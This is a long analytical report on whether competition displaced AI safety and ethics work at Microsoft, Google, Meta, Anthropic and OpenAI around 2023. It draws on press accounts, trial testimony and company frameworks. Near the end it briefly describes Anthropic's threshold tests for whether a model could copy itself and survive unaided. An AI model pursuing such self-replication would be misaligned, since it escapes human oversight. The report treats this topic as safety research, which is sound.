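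The team had already shrunk from about 30 members at its peak in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the reorganisation in a recorded meeting. He said the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models to customers "at a very high speed", so most of the team would move to other groups. When an employee asked him to reconsider, he said he didn't think he would, because the pressures remained the same.

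This recording is unusually good evidence because a manager told the affected employees that speed was the reason for shrinking their ethics team, apparently without expecting the public to hear it. But he said this in October, before ChatGPT was released, so the race that followed ChatGPT cannot have caused the largest known cut. The pressure came from Microsoft's own investment in OpenAI. Team members also told Platformer that leaders lost interest in long-term thinking as they tried to ship AI tools faster than rivals, which suggests that competition was already part of the motive.

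The ethics team had also lost at least part of an earlier argument, before the chatbot race began. In 2022 it warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from written descriptions, could imitate living artists so closely that people would struggle to tell the copies from the originals. It suggested blocking artists' names from the descriptions. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in a few countries that October without doing this. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

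In Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (May 2023), Crampton gave the company's version. Microsoft had moved members of the team into user research and design groups, and had invested in the team that sold OpenAI's models to business customers. The final closure affected seven people. Crampton argued that a single team could never make a whole company responsible. Her Office of Responsible AI continued to coordinate the rules, while senior leaders and a network of "champions" in each business group were supposed to make sure people followed them.

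Crampton counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. A year later, Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) put the number at over 400 by the end of 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024) reported that more than half were full time, which would mean full-time staff had grown from 129 to more than 200. Some of the additional people were existing employees, so part of the growth may have come from renaming existing jobs.

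The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, was unimpressed. In *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), it assumed that the 400 people did the work of 300 full-time staff, or about 4% of the 7,133 AI employees in an outside estimate for March 2023. Microsoft's own figure of 129 full-time staff, from about the same time as that estimate, gives 1.8%. Neither percentage shows whether the share fell, because Microsoft published no comparable figure for 2021 or 2022.

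General layoffs do not explain well why Microsoft closed the team. The company was cutting 10,000 jobs, less than 5% of its workforce, but it cut every remaining job on this team. Montgomery attributed the October reorganisation to pressure for speed. Microsoft clearly lost a central group whose members could question a design while engineers were still working on it. Whether it also lost ethics work overall depends on what the transferred staff did in their new jobs, which neither Microsoft nor the reporters have said.

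### Google's code red and the release of Bard

Google built chatbots years before ChatGPT but kept them from the public. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but considered it too risky to release, according to three people who knew about the decision. Two researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pushed the company to release their chatbot and quit after managers stalled, as Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* recounts.

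The companies had business and legal reasons for this caution, as well as concern for the public. The blog New Savanna (2023) quotes a New York Times article, based on more than 80 interviews, which reports that big technology companies had feared "economic and legal mayhem" as well as rogue chatbots. Google also had a very profitable search engine to protect. The same article found that these fears mattered less once ChatGPT was out.

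Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, changed the company's plans within nine days in December 2022 because he wanted a set of AI products ready immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to persuade the executives on Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, who discussed product safety, to give up their usual caution. Jen Gennai, director of the Responsible Innovation group, recalled Walker's message in a recording that reporters heard: "This is the company priority". Some executives said they would maintain safety standards anyway.

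Inside Google this was a "code red". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that January that the company had also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms. In April, Bloomberg published a detailed report based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, which Insurance Journal reprinted as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

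Google scored its products' readiness in areas such as child safety and fairness, its term for reducing bias. In December 2022, Gennai told her group that child safety still had to reach 100%. For fairness, she said, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", and that could be enough to launch. This is the most specific description in any of the cases of a company relaxing a standard to save time. It also supports a prediction of the race models, that companies first reduce protection against harms that do little damage to the company itself.

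One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar", and another found that its advice on scuba diving would probably lead to serious injury or death. In February someone wrote "please do not launch" in an internal group, and nearly 7,000 people saw the message.

In March, two of Gennai's reviewers recommended in their risk evaluation that Google block the release. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. She answered that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and had "actually added more risks and harms". She told Bloomberg that she then passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they decided to go ahead. In neither reply, as quoted, did she deny removing the recommendation. An anonymous former senior employee dismissed her defence in crude terms in Fox Business'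 *Former Google employee*, but the published excerpt contains little evidence to settle the matter.

Gennai also said that because Bard was an "experiment", the reviewers were not supposed to give an opinion on whether to release it. According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had chosen that word hoping the public would forgive the product's faults. If both accounts are right, the label also meant that reviewers only listed what might go wrong with the product instead of judging whether it was ready.

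Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March, through a waiting list. *Google just opened up a waitlist for its 'Bard' chatbot* (Liedtke, 2023) described the release as an answer to Microsoft's early lead. Google said it had kept the release small because of the internal debate, and that further training, filters and warnings had made Bard safer. Some employees agreed that the checks were sufficient and thought Bard was safer than its competitors.

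Google's chatbot launch is the best-documented case of displacement in the press reports. Google had held back earlier chatbots, but after a rival released one, it launched its own against its reviewers' written advice. Layoffs and reorganisations cannot explain a decision about when to release a product. The main doubt is how much power the reviewers ever had. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products had always been almost entirely voluntary, except on sensitive subjects such as biometrics and children, so the reviewers may have lost influence more than formal authority.

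The evidence about Google's ethics staff is weaker. In 2021 Google promised to double its AI ethics team. Employees told Bloomberg that by 2023 the group was demoralised and had instructions not to get in the way of new AI tools. The responsible AI team lost at least three members in January 2023, including its head of governance, when Google and its parent company cut about 12,000 jobs. Nobody can say whether the team lost a larger share of its staff than the rest of the company without knowing how big it was. Google said it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles.

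Some of the complaints also began long before the code red. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a researcher who resigned in early 2023, citing "research censorship", had clashed with Google over a critical paper in January 2022. Another former employee said managers routinely discouraged work on fairness because it interfered with "real work". Google's ethics staff had struggled since Gebru's departure, and the race gave their managers one more reason to overrule them.

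### Meta's Responsible AI team

In January 2023, some Meta employees also circulated internal memos urging the company to speed up its approval process for AI, according to one employee cited in an article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Meta had recently moved too fast with Galactica, a model for writing about science. It took the model down in November 2022, three days after launch, because users showed that it invented research.

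In November 2023 the technology site The Information reported, citing an internal post, that Meta was breaking up its Responsible AI team. Most members would join the group that built generative AI products, and others would work on Meta's AI infrastructure. Jon Carvill, a spokesman, said that Meta would continue to invest in responsible AI and that the former members would still support that work across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier in the year that layoffs had greatly diminished the team, and that it could do little without long negotiations with other groups.

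All three explanations fit part of this story. Meta cut more than 20,000 jobs between November 2022 and the following spring, which may explain why the team shrank. The break-up was a reorganisation that moved people to the part of the company competing hardest with OpenAI and Google. They may have gained influence there by working closer to the product if they kept looking for bias and other harms, but that work was displaced if their managers had them build features instead. Published accounts do not establish which happened.

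Meta had also disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, before ChatGPT's release and during a slump in profits. The second closure came 14 months later, after the chatbot race had begun, which suggests that Meta was willing to dissolve central ethics teams for more than one reason. No leaked recording or email connects the second closure to a competitor, so it is much weaker evidence of displacement than what Montgomery told his staff at Microsoft.

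### Anthropic's delay of Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it. In "Core Views on AI Safety", an essay published in March 2023, the company said it had preferred to use the model for safety research and generally tried not to speed up the development of more capable AI by showing what was possible. It said it was now deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed. On 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, Anthropic ended a private trial with partner companies and began offering Claude more widely, though customers still had to request access. It opened a chat website to the public only in July, with Claude 2.

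If this account is accurate, Anthropic had a chatbot months before ChatGPT came out and held it back to its own disadvantage. It might have won many of the users who went to OpenAI. None of the other cases from 2022 involves a company giving up a possible lead because it thought the industry was moving too fast.

But Anthropic ended the delay once a rival had released a similar product. That is consistent with its reasoning, since a launch does less to start a race that others have already started. It also made the length of the delay depend on the least cautious company. Anthropic was in the position of the firm that pauses alone in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and holding Claude back did not visibly delay ChatGPT.

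Money may have played a part in this case, though layoffs and reorganisation did not. FTX, which had invested about $500 million in Anthropic, collapsed in November 2022, and a company that must pay for ever larger training runs eventually needs customers. The essay does not discuss this. No employee has produced emails that would confirm or contradict the company's account, and Anthropic did not publish its safety framework until September 2023, so there was no written standard to compare the launch with.

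Claude's release is therefore not clear evidence of displacement. Competition very probably affected the timing, but nobody has shown that Anthropic shortened its tests or overruled its reviewers. It gave up a policy of waiting, which it had adopted to slow the race rather than because it had found this model unsafe.

### How typical the cases are

Press reports can badly exaggerate how often ethics staff are overruled, because staff seldom call a reporter about an argument they won. Suppose ethics staff object to 20 launches, and managers cancel ten and go ahead with the other ten. If the press reports half of the overruled objections but only one in ten of the cancellations, readers will hear of five launches that went ahead over objections and one that was cancelled. They will conclude that managers nearly always overrule ethics staff, when managers did so half the time.

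Some of what is known about restraint became public only by accident or because disclosure suited someone. Meena's risks became news mainly after ChatGPT had made Google look slow, and Anthropic had good reason to publicize its patience. The agreement between the Bloomberg and New York Times reports is reassuring, but they may not be independent, since both describe the same risk evaluation at Google and neither names most of its sources.

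Interview studies avoid part of this problem because researchers recruit people by job, whether or not they have a dispute to report. Sanna Ali and three colleagues interviewed ethics workers at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). These workers struggled to get ethics prioritised when everyone around them was working towards the next product launch. Their companies rewarded what could be measured, and ethics was hard to measure. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they needed to do their work. Raising ethical concerns was often a personal risk, particularly for people from marginalised groups.

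The last finding about reorganisations is useful for judging the closures at Microsoft and Meta. Ethics staff who are moved to a product team lose contacts and knowledge that they spent years building, even though the move may look neutral on an organisation chart.

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) studied the narrower question of whether AI companies let the public influence their systems. They held 12 interviews between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them with people working in the industry. Companies consulted the public only piecemeal and gave participants no decision-making power. Consultation was expensive, and companies had no incentive to be open about it. Most of the interviews took place before or just after ChatGPT appeared, so the race that followed can hardly have caused these problems.

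The broadest evidence is in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 studies of people working in the industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies, or about three quarters, mention that companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Ethics staff often had to fit their work into product teams' schedules, so they had time only for superficial tests. Managers often resisted ethics work that would cost money or delay a launch.

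Deng and colleagues cite these complaints from 2019, 2020 and 2021 as well as from 2024 and 2025, but do not report whether they became more common after ChatGPT. The complaints make the cases at Microsoft and Google look typical of the industry, but the earlier ones also weaken the idea that 2023 was a turning point, because much of what employees described to reporters that spring was already normal.

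Some things improved over the same years. Before 2022, people usually tested for bias on their own initiative or after a scandal. In studies from 2023 onwards, more companies had specialist staff, regular procedures and internal rules. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Following the same people makes this better evidence of change than comparing different samples, but it doesn't show that companies delayed products over ethical concerns.

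The review has weaknesses. Five of its nine authors worked at Microsoft Research, though their main finding is unflattering to the company. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Two thirds relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so the literature describes pressure much better than it measures its effects. A study that mentions low priority may also be reporting what only a few people said.

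According to the review, start-ups, which may fail if a rival gets ahead, found it harder than large technology companies to make room for responsible AI, even when their staff recognised the need for it. Andreessen, who predicts that competition makes companies careful, would expect the opposite, though start-ups also have less money and fewer specialists. On the other hand, several studies found that teams put more effort into explaining their systems' decisions once customers asked for it. Employees elsewhere won their managers' support by pointing to privacy law or the European Union's coming rules on AI.

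## Sworn testimony and documents from OpenAI

Most people who described the launches at Microsoft and Google spoke to reporters anonymously. OpenAI's leaders had to answer questions about 2023 by name and under oath because Elon Musk sued the company.

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, gave it about $38 million and left its board in 2018. His lawsuit accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. A federal court in Oakland, California, heard the case in April and May 2026. According to the news site Sources, the court had already unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of several depositions, which are sworn interviews held before trial.

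The lawsuit was about money and control, so safety came up mainly when it helped one side attack the other. Musk presented himself as a defender of AI safety. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that he had been content with a for-profit company when he expected to run it. Much of the table below comes from testimony recorded in KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse, and nearly every witness had something to gain or lose.

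| Witness | Position in 2023 | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Founder of xAI, a new rival | Suing OpenAI while competing with it |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Defendant, with an indirect stake in the company |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Defendant, with a stake worth about $30 billion |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and director | Still owns part of OpenAI, but founded a rival in 2024 |
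| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Runs a rival, Thinking Machines Lab |
| Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley | Directors | Voted to fire Altman and have that decision to defend |
| Shivon Zilis | Director until early 2023 | Works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him |
| Rosie Campbell | Safety and policy employee | Left after OpenAI closed her team |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Microsoft was a defendant and a major investor |
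| Zico Kolter | Not yet at OpenAI | Director since August 2024 |

Several of these witnesses gave testimony that hurt the side they would be expected to help, which is the most convincing kind.

### ChatGPT's release and the test in India

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that this happened "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Her ties to Musk are a reason to treat her testimony with caution, but Toner, who has no such ties, had already said on a podcast in 2024 that the directors learned about ChatGPT from Twitter.

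This was a failure of oversight more clearly than a failure of safety. ChatGPT ran on a model much like ones OpenAI already sold to programmers, and the company called it a research preview, so managers may have thought it too minor to mention. Competition may have affected the release date, though. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some OpenAI executives had worried that another company would release a chatbot first. If so, OpenAI was already hurrying to beat rivals before the release of ChatGPT, which is supposed to have started the race.

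The test in India is a clearer case of a missed safety check. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board that was meant to review new models before release. Campbell testified that Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to have procedures that people reliably followed by the time its models became more dangerous.

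The Wall Street Journal dated the test to around the winter of 2022 in a March 2025 article that Musk's lawyers used as an exhibit. It reported that OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway, just after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned the test. It also reported that Altman told the directors the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, but Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

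Unlike the reporters who covered Bing's public launch, Campbell named a required review that had not taken place when people began using the model. The lapse was limited, because GPT-4 went through months of testing before OpenAI released it under its own name. No witness has said that Microsoft went ahead because of a competitor. Microsoft may have been in a hurry, or its engineers may not have realised that a small test needed permission.

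The test's date also weakens it as evidence for displacement in 2023. If people were already bypassing the safety board in late 2022, the race in spring 2023 did not cause the problem, and the board already had little authority. The board may even have improved. Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner, in her deposition, described making AI models as "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear way to test for safety. But Toner also said the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She had voted to fire Altman, so she had little reason to flatter the company's procedures.

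### The promise of 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team under Sutskever and another researcher, Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It called the project Superalignment, gave it four years, and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. That OpenAI made this promise while competing with other AI companies makes it unlikely that it was simply abandoning safety for products.

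But the promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power. OpenAI could have kept it in full while the team's share of the company's total became very small. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have owed the team 20 units over four years, or an average of five a year. If the company used 100 units in 2024 and 200 in 2025, five units would be 5% of the total in the first year and 2.5% in the second.

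The team apparently did not get even that much. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Later that month Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics chips and had never come close to providing 20%. OpenAI closed the team, saying it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research. It could instead have answered that it still had three years to keep the promise, which set no minimum for any one year.

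Reports disagree about when OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Piedmont Exedra's summary of Campbell's testimony suggests she learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both Superalignment and her own AGI Readiness team (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most things people can). News reports from May 2024 say Superalignment ended that month, when both its leaders left. They are better evidence of the date than a summary of what a witness remembered two years later. Superalignment therefore lasted about ten months. OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, so the court report probably combined the two closures.

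Leike, who had run the affected safety team, said directly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. He soon joined Anthropic, which gives him an interest, but Fortune's sources supported his complaint about chips. Neither he nor they spoke under oath. It would also help to know how OpenAI divided its chips among all its teams, since every AI company was short of them and OpenAI may have refused product managers' requests too. Most of what Leike described seems to have happened in the months before he resigned, so it is better evidence about early 2024 than about the launches of early 2023.

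### Helen Toner's paper

Toner sat on OpenAI's board and worked at a research centre at Georgetown University. In October 2023 she and two colleagues published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. They recommended "costly signals", meaning statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if the sender backs down. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude, which they contrasted with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to have spurred.

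An OpenAI director had in effect published the argument that competition displaces safety and named her own company's product as the cause. Altman objected and told colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight.

Sutskever was unhappy too, although he led the Superalignment team at the time. In his October 2025 deposition, which a forum user posted as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called the paper "strange" and said that publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. He no longer remembered what it criticised, only that it praised Anthropic. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea.

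In the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer hinted at another motive by asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, which funds effective altruism and AI safety. She also asked about Holden Karnofsky, who was linked to Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The connection is real, but it does not make the paper's argument wrong.

Sutskever did not take Toner's side at first, so the dispute was not simply between safety and business. A director's public criticism would cause trouble at most companies, but the paper mattered more for what followed. The New Yorker reported in December 2023 that Altman approached directors one at a time about replacing Toner, and that some of them, after talking to each other, thought he had misrepresented their views to one another. By then the directors were asking whether they could believe him.

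### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers

On 6 November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version of GPT-4 that could handle longer documents. Murati's testimony about it became the most widely reported safety evidence of the trial. Peters (2026) reports her testimony about a new model in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, and Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

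She said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need review by the deployment safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". As a precaution, she made sure the board reviewed the model anyway.

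Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued at trial that OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo without any review, and some people came away with that impression. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion rested on assumptions Molo had supplied, and the judge had told the jury that what lawyers say is not evidence.

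Sutskever had repeated the accusation about Altman in a memo to the directors, under the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB" (the deployment safety board). Under questioning, he said he had got the story from Murati, had never spoken to Kwon about it, and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. He had once thought he knew whether Altman opposed the review, but later realised he did not know.

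Murati is therefore the only one of the three describing something she did herself. Her account damages Altman, but it also clears OpenAI of skipping the review altogether. The safety board most likely reviewed GPT-4 Turbo. It is less certain that the board finished before the launch, or that its opinion could have delayed it.

Altman's motive is also uncertain. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or believed that a new version of an approved model did not need a second review. He may also have wanted to save time, which would be displacement if a competitor was the reason for his hurry. Whatever his reason, the procedure was weak, because the model would apparently have avoided review on the chief executive's word if Murati had not enquired further.

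### The firing and return of Altman

The independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had asked Sutskever for evidence about Altman's behaviour. He sent them 52 pages as a disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He did not send a copy to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not checked the stories with the other people named in them, he said that it had not occurred to him.

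On 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman for being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way, but more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave. By the next day, Nadella had lawyers preparing a new company to employ them, according to California Insider's report on his testimony. He said he wanted to stop recruiters from poaching them. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon, in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

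Some people had reasons besides money for wanting Altman back. Campbell signed the letter asking for his return because she feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. She testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". When Altman texted her during his absence to ask whether things were going in a good or bad direction, she replied "Sam this is very bad" (Fortune, 2026).

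Sutskever also described two events that help explain why the directors had so few allies. He recalled that when executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever strongly opposed it and recalled Toner as the most supportive. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

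Altman was back within five days, and accelerationists celebrated. Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". The nonprofit board had existed partly to overrule investors when the mission required it. When it used its greatest power, removing the chief executive, an investor and almost the whole staff opposed it, and it had to give way. Any later director who considers removing a chief executive over safety will remember that. But whether November 2023 was a defeat for safety depends on why the directors removed Altman.

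### Safety, honesty or commerce

Former directors testified that they removed Altman for behaviour "related to his honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). McCauley listed similar concerns and described "repeated crisis events" that came from his conduct. Murati said her own criticism was "completely management related". *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "Not always" when asked whether Altman had been candid with her by the autumn of 2023.

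An outside investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which two new directors hired after Altman's return, reached much the same conclusion. OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the firm had found a breakdown of trust, and that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or about the pace of development. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result and published only a summary. Still, Altman, Murati and the directors who fired him all described the crisis as one of trust, though they disagreed about who was to blame.

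The timing of Sutskever's doubts makes it harder to blame the chatbot race for Altman's removal. He testified that he had been considering the removal for "at least a year". He had waited for several directors to leave, so that a majority of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam". His doubts therefore began around ChatGPT's release or earlier, and he had made up his mind long before GPT-4 Turbo.

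Safety was still one of the directors' concerns. Nadella recalled them mentioning safety protocols as well as lying, though he was not persuaded and called the affair "amateur city". Several of the statements that directors distrusted were about safety reviews, including those for the three GPT-4 features. Toner said in 2024 that inaccurate information from Altman had made it practically impossible for the board to tell how well OpenAI's safety procedures were working. McCauley worried about weak oversight because, as AI improved, "the stakes were going to get a lot higher".

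The best reading is that the directors fired Altman because they no longer trusted him, and that trust mattered so much to them partly because they were responsible for safety. On that reading, the two sides did not split over a product decision. The directors did not demand that OpenAI withdraw GPT-4 Turbo or slow down. Nobody has shown that Altman would have been more candid if OpenAI had had no competitors.

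Campbell's testimony is more useful on displacement than anything said about the firing. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her testimony that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people often talked about safety. Over time it became "more like a product-focused organization". Then it closed both teams that worked on long-term dangers. She could have looked for another job in the company but saw none that would let her continue the same work. She left, as did about half of her team.

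She testified for Musk, but under cross-examination she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of his own company, xAI. Her description is believable and matches Leike's, but any account of a changing atmosphere is hard to interpret. OpenAI grew very quickly in these years, and if most of the new employees worked on products, safety would have come up less often in conversation even if nobody had stopped working on it. The closures are firmer evidence, but they came in 2024.

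### OpenAI's defence

Altman told the jury that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that he also argued only a for-profit structure could raise enough money to develop AI that was both safe and powerful. He added that if OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to sell a piece of research, Microsoft would have no right to sell it either.

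When OpenAI's lawyers pressed Campbell on the same point about money, she accepted that building AGI probably required a great deal of funding. But she said that the computing power behind commercial products was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. On her view, OpenAI could have served its purpose without trying to be first. OpenAI argues that a laboratory that falls far behind has no influence over how others build AGI, so it has to sell products now to be in a position to be careful later. Anthropic gives a similar reason for competing.

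Kolter, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, was the strongest witness for OpenAI's safety work. He said that about 200 people worked on it, some on safeguards within the models and others on monitoring how customers used them. That is between 4% and 5% of OpenAI's staff of about 4,500, but without a comparable figure for 2022, nobody can tell whether the share has risen or fallen. Kolter also said it had not been his experience that the company "prioritized profit over safety". He knows the subject and the company well, but he joined the board nine months after the crisis and could not speak from experience about 2023.

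OpenAI's witnesses also accused Musk himself of recklessness. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, described a staff meeting in February 2018 where Musk said he was leaving to build AGI elsewhere. Achiam told him that racing would be unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues including Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a trophy shaped like a jackass. Brockman recalled Musk saying at the time that catching up was the most important thing, and that there was no point in the sheep "dictating safety" if the wolves were not.

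Achiam's stake in OpenAI is worth more than $50 million and Brockman's far more, so both stood to gain from making Musk look careless. But if their accounts are accurate, Musk believed more than four years before ChatGPT that a careless rival, Google, would make his own caution pointless, which is how teams reason in Armstrong's model. Musk agreed in court that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk.

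### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors decided that Musk had sued too late. Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, then dismissed the case. The jury's role was advisory, but she adopted its verdict. The law gave Musk two or three years to sue, depending on the claim, and OpenAI had argued that he knew about its plans for a for-profit company long before he filed in 2024. Musk said he would appeal.

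The verdict does not settle any question about safety, because the jurors could find that Musk had sued too late without deciding whether Altman had lied to Murati, whether Microsoft should have waited for a review in India, or whether OpenAI had given its safety researchers the computers it promised. The judge had said before the trial that the case would depend partly on whether jurors found the witnesses credible, but they did not need to judge credibility once they had ruled on the dates.

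A verdict for Musk would not have settled much more about safety. He would have shown that OpenAI's leaders had misused a charity, but not whether they had tested their products carefully.

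## The safety commitments of 2023 and how far they were kept

In 2023 no American law set a general standard for testing chatbots. The companies had only their own promises, and they made the most important of these in the second half of that year, while they were competing to release chatbots. This timing is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the displacement argument, that competition pushed safety aside. If it had, the companies should have been dropping safety rules, but they were writing their first ones. Still, a promise is easy to keep until a company has to give something up for it, so what the companies did after 2023 matters more than what they announced.

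### What the companies promised

In July 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Amazon and the start-up Inflection made eight voluntary commitments. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they agreed to:

- have staff and outsiders probe new models for dangers, from help with weapons to bias and discrimination;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
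- protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- publish the abilities, limits and test results of major new models;
- give priority to research on bias, privacy and other harms to society;
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, so the chatbots of that spring were exempt from them. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies accountable. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding rules (*Biden-Harris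 Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, CNAS, 2023).

In September Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework from a frontier lab. It borrowed the idea of safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Claude 2 was at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or if it completed half of the tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and survive without help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models improved faster than its precautions. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, described this promise to pause as perhaps the policy's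 most notable feature.

In a non-binding agreement at the Bletchley summit in November, all five frontier labs accepted that governments should take part in testing their next models before and after release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had still not given Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to models before release. Later that year, the British and American institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

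OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December, a month after its board dismissed Altman. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the company would rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in several categories, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

### How a threshold triggers a precaution

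Anthropic's 2023 policy had the most detailed procedure. The company would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were meant to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger began. If the danger began at 600 units, the warning level would be 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, well above the warning level but still below the danger.

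If a test gave a warning, Anthropic would take these steps:

1. If the security measures for the next level were ready, switch them on and continue training.
2. If they were not ready, pause training and find out whether the test had been too sensitive.
3. After a false alarm, write better tests, update the policy and resume.
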